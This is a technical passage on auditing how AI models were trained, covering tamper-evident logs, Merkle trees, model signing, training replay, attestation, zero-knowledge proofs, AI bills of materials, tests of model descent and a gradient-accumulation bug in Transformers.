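The people with the most reason to rewrite a log often run the server that stores it. For instance, an engineer who did more than was approved may be able to edit the log afterwards to hide it. A hash chain makes most such edits detectable, because each entry's hash is computed from its text and the previous entry's hash.

Here are three entries from the bank's log, with invented hashes shortened to four characters. The first entry has no predecessor, so the library by Ojewale and colleagues puts "GENESIS" in its predecessor field.

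| Entry | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1. 13 Feb: committee approves up to 5% of web customers | GENESIS | 3fa1 |
| 2. 20 Apr: engineer 31 raises the share to 40% | 3fa1 | b27c |
| 3. 4 May: engineer 31 replaces prompt 12 with prompt 13 | b27c | 08e5 |

Suppose engineer 31 later changes "40%" in entry 2 to "5%", the share the committee approved. The auditor's software recomputes the entry's hash and gets 61d9 instead of b27c. The engineer could overwrite b27c with 61d9, but entry 3 still contains b27c as its previous hash, so the check would fail there.

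The check misses deletions from the end of the chain. Without entry 3, entries 1 and 2 still form a valid chain, since neither depends on what came later. The check also misses a change to entry 2 if the engineer recomputes every hash from there on. The new chain ends in c4f0 instead of 08e5, but it is still consistent.

In *AuditWeave*, Nakrani (2026) tested a small logging library that took about four seconds to record a chain of 100,000 entries and just over one second to verify it. Verification caught an edited, moved, deleted or inserted entry in all 2,000 trials. But Nakrani acknowledges that the library cannot stop someone who controls the storage from recomputing the whole chain. At the speeds measured, this would take very little time.

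Someone outside the bank should hold a checkpoint of the log, meaning its length and latest hash (here, "3 entries, 08e5"), not a checkpoint of a model's weights. The shortened log has only two entries and the rebuilt one ends in the wrong hash, so both fail the check. Ojewale and colleagues write that replaying the chain confirms that nobody has altered or truncated the log, but this is true only up to the latest outside checkpoint. If the bank sends its auditor a checkpoint every midnight, engineer 31 has until midnight to rewrite the day's entries.

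### Merkle trees and transparency logs

To check one entry of a chain against a later checkpoint, an auditor needs every entry in between, and some may be confidential. A Merkle tree removes that requirement. The software hashes each entry, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single hash, called the root, remains. The root serves as the checkpoint.

In a log of eight entries, an operator can prove that entry 3 is included by supplying three hashes: the hash of entry 4, the hash that covers entries 1 and 2, and the hash that covers entries 5 to 8. The auditor hashes entry 3, combines the result with each of these in turn and compares the final hash with the root. Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to the proof, so a proof for one entry among a million (about 2<sup>20</sup>) needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each.

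A transparency log is a public log built on such a tree. Its operator regularly publishes a signed root, and anyone can ask for proof that the log includes a given entry. The operator can also prove that today's tree adds to yesterday's without changing or removing any entries. Web browsers rely on such logs to expose certificates that an authority has issued for a website by mistake or under attack. A dishonest operator might still show different roots to different people, so independent monitors need to compare the roots they receive.

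An AI developer can keep its records private and put only their root in a public log. An auditor who later receives the records can confirm that they existed when the root was logged and have not changed since. The developer and the auditor should agree beforehand which log to use and how often the developer must post a root. Otherwise the developer could commit to several versions of its records and reveal only the most flattering one.

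### Signing models and datasets

A model includes configuration files and a tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, as well as weights, so a hash of the weights alone does not protect the whole model. In 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, published a specification for model signing that covers all of these. The signing tool lists every file with its hash in a manifest and signs the manifest, so replacing any file makes verification fail. The tool stores the signature in a separate file and leaves the weights unchanged. A dataset is also a collection of files, so a developer can sign it the same way.

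The developer may sign with its own key or use Sigstore, a public service that links a signature to an identity, such as an employee's email address or an automated build system. Sigstore issues a certificate that lasts only minutes, so the developer has no long-lived secret key to lose. It also records the signature in a transparency log, which the developer can monitor for signatures others make in its name.

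If Cursor had signed Composer 2, customers could have confirmed that the files came from Cursor, but they would not have learned about Kimi K2.5. A more useful signed statement would also include the training run's identifier and the hashes of its starting weights and data. The company could still lie, but an auditor could test its specific claims.

### Why a second record is needed

This protection does not make a log true or complete. SWE-agent, the harness whose records lacked some tool calls, shows how a gap can arise without dishonesty. It accepts only one tool call per reply. When the model sends three, SWE-agent rejects the reply, prompts the model for a single call, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection.

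Dai and colleagues examined 365 records that nobody had altered and found 33 that would mislead a reader. Nearly all of the 33 came from SWE-agent. They could find these because they kept a second record at two points that no harness can avoid, where it calls the model and where it acts on the computer. The company that supplied one of the models stored its own copy of every call, and those copies matched the second record byte for byte.

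A training run also cannot avoid using processors, which the computing platform can count and bill for, and a large run has to send data between servers. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, propose that an auditor install a device on the network cables to hash this traffic. The trainer would later have to show that the recorded training steps produce the same messages. They argue that without an independent record like this, a trainer could invent a consistent set of records for computation that never took place. The device would provide only partial coverage because it would miss traffic between processors inside one server. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* also uses network taps as its default source of evidence.

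### Re-running the training

The platform's log for model M lists three fine-tuning runs and the hash of the final weights. All the hashes could be correct even if the listed data wasn't used to train those weights. To test this, an auditor can repeat the training and see whether it produces the same result.

To replay a training run, the auditor needs the code, the settings, the data in its original order and the complete state at the point where the replay starts. That state includes the weights, the random number generator's position in its sequence, and the running averages of earlier updates kept by the optimiser, the algorithm that sets how far each weight moves. If the developer saved only the weights, a replay from the middle of the run will diverge from the original.

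*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes how to settle a dispute after an auditor has repeated a run. Both sides save the weights at the same intervals and build Merkle trees from hashes of those weights. If the roots differ, they compare hashes further down the tree until they find the first interval where the results diverge. With about a thousand saved points, this takes around ten comparisons. A judge then needs to repeat only that interval to find out who is wrong.

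But the auditor must first repeat the entire run, which is prohibitively expensive for the largest models. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite estimates of $60 million to $120 million for training a model like Meta's open Llama 3.1 405B.

### Why two honest runs can differ

Computers round the result of almost every arithmetic operation, so the order in which numbers are added can change the answer. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts from the left, 100.4 rounds to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101.

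Training involves enormous numbers of such sums. A graphics processor splits each one among thousands of parallel threads, and different types of processor split it differently. The resulting discrepancies are tiny at first but can grow, because each update starts from the result of the last. Srivastava and colleagues trained models on three types of Nvidia processor with the same software, seed and deterministic settings, and still got different weights.

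*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes determinism, where one machine repeats its own result exactly, from reproducibility, where different machines agree to the last bit. The "deterministic mode" in common training software provides only determinism. Machines differ in the order in which they add numbers, in whether they round once or twice when computing *a* × *b* + *c*, and in whether they treat extremely small numbers as zero. The same seed also produces different random numbers on different makes of processor.

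Researchers have removed these differences in two ways. Srivastava and colleagues train at higher precision than the final model needs and then round. When a value is close to the boundary between rounding up and down, the trainer logs the direction so that the auditor can round the same way. Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn instead wrote a library that performs every operation in one fixed order on all supported hardware. They used it to train Open-1B and published the data, code and intermediate checkpoints. Anyone can replay a step of that training on an ordinary computer and compare the result bit for bit. The Gensyn team hopes that many volunteers will together cover the whole run.

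Exact reproduction slows training because the fixed order of operations it requires is rarely the fastest one for a given processor. The slowdown is modest when the auditor uses the same hardware as the trainer. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that determinism added 1.6% to 8.2% to the training time of a 7-billion-weight model on eight Nvidia H100 processors. Reinforcement learning is harder to reproduce because the model also generates text during training, and that generation must be exact too. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes an early method for bit-identical generation that reduced throughput by about 61.5%. Engineers later cut the loss to about 34% and extended the method to reinforcement learning.

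### Replaying a sample of steps

An auditor who cannot repeat a whole run can replay randomly chosen parts of it. The trainer saves states during the run and gives the auditor a hash that covers all of them. The auditor draws the steps to check only after receiving the hash, because a trainer who knew the choice in advance could behave well on just those steps.

Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, work out the chance of catching a cheat. If *k* of a run's *N* steps are bad and the auditor replays *s* of them, the chance of picking at least one bad step is

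1 − C(*N* − *k*, *s*) / C(*N*, *s*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. For a run of 200 steps and a sample of ten, the chance is 5% with one bad step, 23% with five and 41% with ten. To reach 90%, the auditor would have to replay 41 steps if ten are bad, but 180 if only one is. Sampling is therefore a good defence against a provider that skips work to save money, which has to skip a lot to save much. It is a poor defence against someone who plants a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a chosen phrase triggers, because a few training examples may be enough.

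Auditors can try to improve their odds by checking suspicious steps first. *ReplayAudit* ranks steps by how much the loss (the model's error) changed and how far the weights moved, then samples more heavily from the top. In tests on a 7-billion-weight model, the top group contained 9 of 15 steps with an altered learning rate but only 1 of 15 skipped updates. In timed audits of a smaller model, the ranking reduced the median time by 49% and 67% for two kinds of learning-rate change but increased it by 38% for skipped updates. The researchers chose the sample sizes for those audits knowing where the bad steps were, which a real auditor would not know. The ranking also relies on figures that the trainer reports, which a careful cheat could smooth.

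Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, shift most of the checking to the trainer's own computers. Their software records a compact fingerprint of the weights at every update in a signed hash chain, and replays a random 1% of updates while training continues. A verifier then checks the chain without repeating the training. If each update independently has a 1% chance of being replayed, the probability that *k* bad updates all go undetected is 0.99<sup>*k*</sup>, so about 300 are needed for a 95% chance of detection. The design requires little extra computation, but its practical form depends on a scrambled program that signs the chain on a machine the trainer controls. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer cannot forge what this program does or extract its code, which an auditor has less reason to assume when facing a determined company.

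### Proof-of-learning and the trouble with tolerances

Proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues introduced in 2021, allows for the differences that arise when training is replayed. The trainer saves intermediate weights along with the settings and a list of the examples in each batch. The verifier replays some of the intervals between saved weights, giving priority to those with the largest updates. An interval passes if the replayed weights are close enough to the saved ones. The method assumes that faking a convincing series of weights would take at least as much computation as training honestly, but researchers later forged some early proofs with less. Storage is another drawback. Srivastava and colleagues estimate that comparing full weights at every step would take over 140 times as much space as their own method.

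A dishonest trainer can exploit the tolerance. Suppose honest replays of a step can differ by 0.001 in some weight, so the auditor accepts any difference up to that size. A trainer who shifts the weight by an extra 0.0009 in the same direction at each of 1,000 steps will pass every check, because each replay starts from the trainer's own saved weights. Unless the rest of the training counteracts these shifts, the weight ends up 0.9 away from the value honest training would have produced. Deliberate changes can add up in this way because they can all go in one direction, whereas rounding errors vary in direction and partly cancel. A trainer might also swap one batch for another that produces almost the same update, as Thudi and colleagues described. Saving the weights less often makes the problem worse, because honest differences grow over a longer interval and the auditor has to set a larger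 tolerance.

In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) try to make the tolerance harder to exploit. They repeat honest training on different processors and measure how much the gradients, which determine how each training step changes the weights, differ. They set limits on the whole spread of differences because a single overall distance could hide a large change to a few weights. None of the attacks they tried succeeded, including one designed with knowledge of the limits. That attack defeated each of three older methods, including proof-of-learning, at least once.

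This is encouraging evidence, but only about the attacks Su and colleagues tried. They aim to detect only deviations that move the gradients beyond the limits, and they leave out attacks on the optimiser's saved state. An exact replay needs no such limits, because any difference shows that something is wrong.

### Hardware attestation

A processor that supports hardware attestation contains a secret key from its manufacturer. When a program starts in the processor's protected mode, the hardware hashes the program's code and signs a report containing the hash. The auditor verifies the signature with the manufacturer's public key and compares the hash with the hash of the code it has reviewed.

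To link a run to a model, the reviewed code must hash the starting weights and each data file as it reads them, hash the final weights, and put all of these hashes in the signed report. Otherwise the auditor learns only that the right program ran, not which weights and data it started from or which model it produced. A run across many processors needs a report from each, and a way to show that they exchanged data only with one another.

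Having processors sign reports about a training run costs far less than repeating the run, and the trainer can keep its data and weights private. But the auditor has to trust the manufacturer and the physical security of the hardware. Srivastava and colleagues warn that the guarantees disappear if an attacker extracts the key from even one processor, since the attacker could then sign reports about runs that never happened. For agreements between countries, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues object that a handful of companies make the chips, so a government would have to trust another country's suppliers. They expect hardware designed for verification to take six to ten years to reach regulators.

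Nvidia's H100 already has a protected mode, but nobody appears to have published an attested training run for a leading model. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that regulators had no technical way to check developers' claims about such runs.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a trainer convince others that it performed a computation correctly without revealing the private data used. The trainer first commits to its data and weights by publishing short fingerprints that tie it to those exact values. It then expresses a training step as a large set of equations and proves that it knows values that satisfy all of them.

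A training step is mostly matrix multiplication, and each number in the result is a long sum. A method called sumcheck lets the verifier test such a sum without adding it up. In each round, the verifier sends a random number and the trainer replies with a short formula. Each round halves what remains to be checked, so a sum of about a million terms takes 20 rounds. A trainer who started from a false total would almost certainly give an inconsistent answer in one of them. A computer can check the finished proof in seconds or less.

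The auditor has to trust only the cryptography and the translation of the training code into equations, not the trainer or a chip maker. The translation is imperfect because the equations use whole numbers, so current systems prove a rounded version of the training rather than the floating-point arithmetic the processors performed. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) therefore guarantees only that a training step is correct within stated approximation tolerances. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) also notes that anyone who can check a proof can learn the training procedure, which many companies regard as a trade secret.

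Producing the proof takes an enormous amount of computation. *zkDL* (2023) could prove an update in under a second, but only for a network of 10 million weights. It has since become possible to prove updates to larger models when they are trained with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. Xia, Xu and Wang report in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) that proving one LoRA step takes 122 to 249 seconds for models of 3 to 13 billion weights, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At 249 seconds per step, a run of 1,000 steps would take almost three days to prove on one processor.

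Some systems avoid this work by proving a property of the finished model instead of its training. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the trainer commits to a finished model, the auditor then chooses some text, and the trainer proves how well the model predicts it. The work required doesn't depend on the length of the training, and the method has run on the main operations of a 13-billion-weight model. Despite the phrase "proof of training" in the paper's title, the method would work equally well for weights the company had copied from someone else.

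### How far each method reaches

| Method | Largest published demonstration | Extra cost | What the auditor has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact re-run of everything | Fine-tuning a model of 117 million weights (Srivastava and colleagues) | The auditor repeats the training | Its own computers |
| Exact replay of chosen steps | Pretraining with 1.61 billion weights (Donaghy and colleagues); fine-tuning with 14 billion (*ReplayAudit*) | Slower arithmetic, storage, and the replays | That the trainer could not predict the choice |
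| Fingerprints, with 1% of updates replayed | 2.02 billion weights (Liu and Sharma) | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | The signing program on the trainer's machine |
| Replay with a tolerance | Language models from the Qwen3 family, among others (Su and colleagues) | 14.3% more computing, after setting the limits | That no harmful change fits within the limits |
| Hardware attestation | Apparently no large training run | Some loss of speed | The chip maker, and the secrecy of every key |
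| Zero-knowledge proof of each step | LoRA steps on 13 billion weights (*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*) | About 1,000 times the cost of the step | The cryptography and the equations |

Kimi K2, the predecessor of the model behind Composer 2, has roughly a trillion weights, over 70 times as many as the largest model in the table. The gap is even wider for pretraining, because the demonstrations at 13 and 14 billion weights covered only fine-tuning.

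Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think that zero-knowledge proofs could reach the scale of leading models within about three years. The trainer would hash intermediate results during the run and prove only randomly chosen pieces afterwards, at an estimated 2% to 10% of the cost of training. They have not built the system, and they list 13 problems to solve first. The design also excludes reinforcement learning and models like Kimi K2 that use only some of their weights for each token. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* more cautiously proposes replaying samples on isolated computers first and turning to zero-knowledge proofs if they mature.

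For M, sampled replay is already practical if the model is of ordinary size. The developer would save the complete training state at regular intervals and give the auditor a Merkle root before the auditor chooses which steps to replay. The auditor could then rerun them on the same type of processor, on the developer's premises if the data is confidential. This has to be arranged before training, because nobody can reconstruct the optimiser's state from the finished weights.

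The replay would start from the base model's weights without checking how they were produced. If the developer downloaded them, evidence about their training has to come from whoever made them.

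## Listing what a model takes from shared toolkits

Developers usually borrow more than the base model. The bank's mortgage assistant, for example, also depends on software that did the arithmetic, code that ran the training and tests that somebody else wrote. An auditor tracing the assistant's origins needs a list of these components and needs to know who can answer questions about each one.

### What each layer passes on

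| Layer | What passes into the new model | Who holds the record |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical library, such as PyTorch | The order and precision of the arithmetic, which slightly change the weights | Maintainers publish the code; the developer knows which version ran |
| Training library, such as Transformers | The training procedure, and every setting the developer left alone | The same |
| Base model | Most of its knowledge and habits, including faults, and its licence terms | The company that trained it |
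| Tokenizer | The way text splits into tokens | Usually the maker of the base model |
| Public datasets | Facts, errors, personal details, sometimes test questions | The publisher knows the sources; the developer knows which version it used |
| Adapters | Small sets of added weights that someone else trained | The adapter's author |
| Evaluation package | No weights, but its scores can decide which checkpoint the developer releases | Maintainers have the test versions; the developer has the results |
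| Hosted fine-tuning service | Settings and processing steps that the customer may not see | The service |
| Model hub, such as Hugging Face | The downloaded files, and whatever description the uploader typed | The hub has the file history; the uploader knows the rest |

Adapters are easy to miss because they start as separate files but no longer appear in the model's list of files once someone merges them into the main weights. The evaluation package matters too, because a scoring bug that favours long answers could lead the developer to release the wrong checkpoint.

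A base model may also be built on another model. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* traces 146 descendants of one IBM model, Granite 3.1, over five generations. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), 7% of downloads on Hugging Face go to models that are at least two rounds of modification away from the original. The bank should therefore follow the chain back to a model trained from scratch.

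### Making the inventory

The developer should make the list before training, while it can still check what it is about to use:

1. Pin the version of every piece of software, including the libraries that other libraries install. An instruction to install "the latest version" may produce a different program next month.
2. Hash every downloaded file, including the tokenizer and configuration files.
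3. Identify the exact base checkpoint. A publisher can replace the files behind a model's name, so the entry needs the hub's identifier for that revision as well as the hash.
4. Save all the settings the run used, and mark which ones the developer chose and which it left at their defaults.
5. Keep a copy of each licence as it stood on the day of the download.

Ojewale and colleagues would also record where the developer obtained the base model, which documents the developer relied on when choosing it, and who is responsible for it.

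Some of this information already comes with the model. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the configuration file of rockchatbot, a small public chat model. The file includes the name of the parent model, microsoft/DialoGPT-small, and the version of the Transformers library, 4.2.2. It doesn't identify the training data or the parent's revision.

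The same file sets several dropout rates to 0.1, so training randomly ignores a tenth of certain values at each step. The file does not show whether the developer chose that rate or kept the library's default without considering it. If the developer relied on the default and the library's maintainers later change it, repeating the training with the same code and a newer library would produce a different model.

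A developer should save a licence's text and copyright notice as well as its name, because the most common open licences let people reuse a work only if they pass on both. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) checked 4,077 models labelled with such a licence and found that 95.8% did not include its full text. Among applications using models that came with both the text and the notice, only 5.75% had kept the notice. A developer that finds the text missing should ask the publisher for it before building a product on the model.

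### Bills of materials

A bill of materials puts such an inventory into a standard format that software can read. Manufacturers first used bills of materials to list the parts of a product, and software companies adopted the idea to track outside code. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) identifies SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the security organisation OWASP, as the two widely adopted formats. Both are formal standards (ISO/IEC 5962 and ECMA-424), and both have added fields for models and datasets.

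Part of a CycloneDX file for the bank's model might look like this, with invented details and shortened hashes:

```json
"components": [
  { "type": "machine-learning-model",
    "name": "mortgage-4",
    "hashes": [{ "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "90bd..." }],
    "pedigree": { "ancestors": [
      { "type": "machine-learning-model",
        "name": "base-model", "version": "2.1",
        "hashes": [{ "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "e71c..." }],
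        "licenses": [{ "license": { "name": "Supplier licence 4" } }] } ] },
    "modelCard": { "modelParameters": {
      "datasets": [{ "ref": "chats-7" }] } } },
  { "type": "data", "bom-ref": "chats-7", "name": "chats-7",
    "hashes": [{ "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "7c1e..." }] },
  { "type": "library", "name": "transformers", "version": "4.57.1" }
]
```

The "pedigree" entry identifies the base model, and "datasets" points to the separate entry for the bank's transcripts. SPDX expresses the same facts as relationships between items. A "descendantOf" relationship links mortgage-4 to the base model, and a "trainedOn" relationship links it to chats-7.

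Other facts have no standard field, so developers record them in free text or not at all. The example lists chats-7 but doesn't show whether the run read all 48,210 transcripts once or the first thousand many times. SPDX has a field for training settings, but no way to mark which of them were defaults. Neither format has an obvious place for the two seeds a developer tried and discarded, or for the developer's reasons for choosing one base model over another. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) argues that the list should also capture the environment in which a model runs, since the model's behaviour depends on that too. CycloneDX lets authors mark a list as complete, but an auditor has to trust them that it is.

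A valid file can therefore contain very little. The 97,940 bills of materials that Erfan and colleagues generated from public information all had the required fields. They averaged 54 out of 100 on the generating tool's own completeness scale, and the best scored 68.7. Only 17% included technical limitations, and only 10% included a safety assessment.

Auditors should also ask how each entry got into the list. *AIBoMGen* (2026) presents a generator that writes and signs the list during training, when software can hash the data it reads. *AIGen* (2026) combines records from training tools with text from a language model. The language model can fill gaps, but auditors should treat its text as a draft until someone has checked it against a record.

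### What public models reveal about their origins

Most models on Hugging Face come with too little information for a useful bill of materials. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a count in which more than 60% of the models there had no documented parent model, though some of those were trained from scratch and have no parent. Erfan and colleagues found that even among models with more than 100 downloads, only 39% had a dataset listed.

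Ajibode and colleagues tried to fill some of the gaps for 317,133 language models. Developers who modify a model tend to add and remove settings in its configuration file in typical ways, such as adding compression settings when they compress it. Ajibode and colleagues trained classifiers on the names of these settings and on the models' tags, then used them to predict missing entries. The predictions were right for 97.7% of model types and 91.3% of intended tasks.

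They also predicted missing licences and methods of modification, such as fine-tuning or merging. The number of family chains with every method labelled rose from 31,795 to 131,788. Their data already linked parent models to their children, so the classifiers did not need to predict which model another came from.

These predictions are useful for studying the whole hub but much less useful for auditing a single model. The classifiers always output a prediction, even when there is little evidence for it. A predicted licence is also just a guess at what the publisher would have chosen, and it doesn't give anyone permission to use the model.

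Stated licences can also mislead. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* found that licences tend to become more permissive from parent model to child, sometimes contrary to the parent's terms. Ajibode and colleagues found conflicts in 36.8% of the licence patterns they reconstructed, most often because a child allowed commercial use when its parent did not. The bank should therefore read the licence of every ancestor as well as that of the model it downloaded.

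### Testing descent from the weights

*We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) proposes inferring missing family links between models from their weights. Such tests can also check a link that a developer denies. In July 2025, an anonymous group compared Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B by measuring how the spread of certain weights varied from layer to layer. The two patterns had a correlation of 0.927. Bin Adil and Aamir recount that people argued about this number for days until someone showed that unrelated models typically score between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied deriving its model from Alibaba's, and no neutral party could repeat the analysis.

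*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) calculates how likely a resemblance between two models is to arise by chance. Each layer of a model contains thousands of units whose order is arbitrary, so swapping two of them, along with their connections, leaves the model's answers unchanged. Training starts from random numbers, so if two models are independent, unit 1 in one should resemble unit 1 in the other no more than it resembles the other's unit 500. Fine-tuning usually changes the units too little to hide their origin.

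The simplest version of the test shuffles the units of one model 99 times and measures its similarity to the other model each time. If the models are independent, the unshuffled pair has a 1% chance of being the most similar of the 100. A faster version matches each unit with its closest counterpart and checks whether the matched units appear in the same order in both models, which can produce far smaller probabilities. Among 21 models with the same architecture, Zhu and colleagues correctly identified all 69 related pairs. One of the models had been trained on another 750 billion tokens, starting from its parent's weights.

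A developer can defeat this test by shuffling the units after fine-tuning, which takes almost no effort. Zhu and colleagues' second test lines the units up before comparing them. Unlike the first, it doesn't give exact probabilities, but it distinguished every related pair they tried from 141 independent pairs. It also works on parts of models, and they used it to identify which layers of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B went into the smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

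Bin Adil and Aamir wanted a test that anyone could run on a laptop. Their tool reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a roughly 15-gigabyte model and compares the sample with 37 known base models. In a trial with eight candidate parents, it identified the right parent for all 13 models and raised no false alarms in 107 comparisons between unrelated models. The trial was small. A tool that raises false alarms 2.8% of the time would have about a 5% chance of raising none in 107 independent comparisons, and these were not fully independent because the same models appeared repeatedly.

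The tool can also estimate the recipe of a merged model, whose maker has blended the weights of several parents. If *x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub> and so on are samples of the parents' weights and *y* is the same sample from the merged model, then roughly

*y* = *a*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *a*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + …, where the shares *a*<sub>1</sub>, *a*<sub>2</sub>, … add up to 1

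The tool finds the shares that fit best. For a model called Monarch-7B, the maker had published shares of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and the tool recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. But it needs a list of possible parents, and if the true parent is missing from it, the tool may divide the shares among more distant ancestors.

Tests on weights do not detect distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on another model's answers. The two models share no weights, so the tests treat them as unrelated. In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) count this as a strength because their test distinguishes true descendants from models that behave alike. But the test would not help an auditor check compliance with a licence that forbids distillation.

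### Testing descent from the answers

Outsiders can examine a model such as Composer 2, which customers can use but not download, only through its answers. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) test whether one model was derived from another by giving both the same random snippets of text and counting how often they choose the same next token. They compare that rate with the rates for several unrelated models, since any two language models will sometimes agree. On two collections with more than 600 models in total, 90% to 95% of the links they reported were real, and they found 80% to 90% of the real links.

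The method did much worse when Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, tested it on models that expected differently formatted prompts. With a threshold that wrongly links 1% of unrelated pairs, it detected 19.4% of related pairs, three other methods detected between 7% and 19%, and Zhang and colleagues' own method detected 87.8%. When every model received the same plain format, their method detected 89.8% and the best of the older methods detected 81.6%.

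The method resembles how scholars trace a manuscript through errors that one scribe copied from another. It selects 40 multiple-choice questions to which the suspected parent consistently gives the same wrong answer and an unrelated model tends to give a different one. It then puts each question to the suspected descendant with the options in four different orders, and counts how often that model makes the parent's mistake.

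A 1% false-alarm rate is low when an auditor tests a single model, but it can produce many false alarms when an auditor screens a large number. If 20 of 1,000 models descend from a particular base, then at the rates Zhang and colleagues report, the test would flag about 18 of the 20 and about 10 of the other 980. More than a third of the flagged models would be false alarms. The researchers advise against basing an accusation on a score alone. They also did not test the method on developers who try to evade it, for example by retraining a model on the kind of question the test uses.

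*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) offers stronger statistical guarantees, but its tests require the original developer's training data. They also require either a lot of text from the suspected model or retraining several models. A developer that wants to be able to prove later that someone copied its model therefore has its own reason to keep the log of its data order.

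These tests may show that two models are related, but they cannot replace an inventory because they do not identify the libraries, settings or licences the developer used.

### Toolkits that write the records

A shared toolkit can make auditing easier by recording much of this information automatically. For *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024) interviewed 35 audit practitioners, who often had to adapt existing tools or build their own. If thousands of developers use the same training software, its makers can write the logging code once, and an auditor can use one program to check all the logs.

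The library by Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian shows how little work logging might take for a developer. Hugging Face's training program, the Trainer, accepts callbacks, pieces of code that it runs at fixed points. The developer creates the library's logging callback with a name for the model and passes it to the Trainer. The callback then writes an entry when training starts, after each pass through the data, after each evaluation, whenever the Trainer saves a checkpoint, and when training ends, so nobody has to copy the settings or scores by hand.

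But developers have to attach the callback themselves, and the log doesn't show runs made without it. Toolkit makers could turn logging on by default, so that avoiding it would take a deliberate step. A developer could still remove it from open-source code, so an auditor should compare the logged runs with the computing bills.

The callback also can record only what passes through the Trainer. If an engineer merges an adapter into the weights after training ends, the merge will not appear in the log. An auditor can detect such a change if the log includes the hash of each checkpoint, because the released file's hash will match none of them.

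Flaws in a toolkit's logging affect everyone who uses it. In Wong's experiments, some runs ignored the batch size written in the script. If a popular toolkit logged the requested value instead of the one in use, thousands of logs would contain the same error, and comparing them would not reveal it. Somebody therefore needs to test the toolkit itself, for example by running a small training job, changing a setting halfway through and checking whether the change appears in the log. One such test would serve every developer who uses that version.

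### Open toolkits and hosted services

A developer who uses an open toolkit can read the code, keep the exact version and repeat a run. With a hosted fine-tuning service, the developer typically uploads examples, chooses a base model by name and receives an identifier for the new model, but often cannot download the weights. The developer may not know which checkpoint the service started from, whether it removed any examples or which default settings it used. If the same job produces a worse model a month later, the developer may have no way to find out what changed.

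The developer can still record the hash of the uploaded file, the exact request, the job's identifier and the service's reply. It should write "unknown" for the rest in the bill of materials, since an auditor might mistake a plausible guess for a fact.

The service has to supply the missing entries. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian suggest that suppliers who do not want to share their raw logs could issue signed pointers to individual log entries, along with a few harmless details such as version numbers and file hashes. Before signing a contract for a fine-tuning job, the developer should ask for the full settings and for hashes of the starting weights, the data as the service used it and the final weights, since the service may not otherwise keep them.

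Hosted services do help auditors in one way, because customers cannot switch off the service's logging. The platform's log was valuable in the claim about model M because the fine-tuning team could not alter it, and a developer has even less control over a separate company's log. If the service agrees to release its records, an auditor checking the developer may therefore learn more from them than from a callback that the developer attached.

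## Finding the models affected by a fault in a shared toolkit

When someone announces a fault in a shared component, every developer that used it has to work out which of its models are affected. A bill of materials shows which models contain the component. The developer also needs to know which settings trigger the fault and whether it changed a model enough to matter.

### The gradient-accumulation error

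A large training batch may not fit in a processor's memory, so developers often split it into smaller ones, add up the gradients from each and update the weights once. This is called gradient accumulation, and it should give the same result as processing the whole batch at once.

Until October 2024, Hugging Face's Transformers library got this wrong. It averaged the loss over the tokens in each small batch, then averaged those averages. Suppose one batch has 10 tokens with a mean loss of 4 and another has 90 tokens with a mean loss of 2. The library's method gives

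(4 + 2) / 2 = 3.0

but the average over all 100 tokens is

(10 × 4 + 90 × 2) / 100 = 2.2

The error also distorts what the model learns. Each token in the short batch has a weight of 1/20 in the average and each token in the long batch has a weight of 1/180, so a token in the short batch has nine times as much influence. If both batches had the same number of tokens, the two methods would give the same average.

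According to Unsloth's *Bugs in LLM Training* (2024), the problem was first discovered in 2021, and Benjamin Marie rediscovered it in early October 2024. Unsloth, which makes fine-tuning software, published the cause on 15 October. A day later, Hugging Face's *Fixing Gradient Accumulation* (2024) announced a correction that divides the total loss by the total number of tokens. The correction covered the most popular models first, and the others were to follow.

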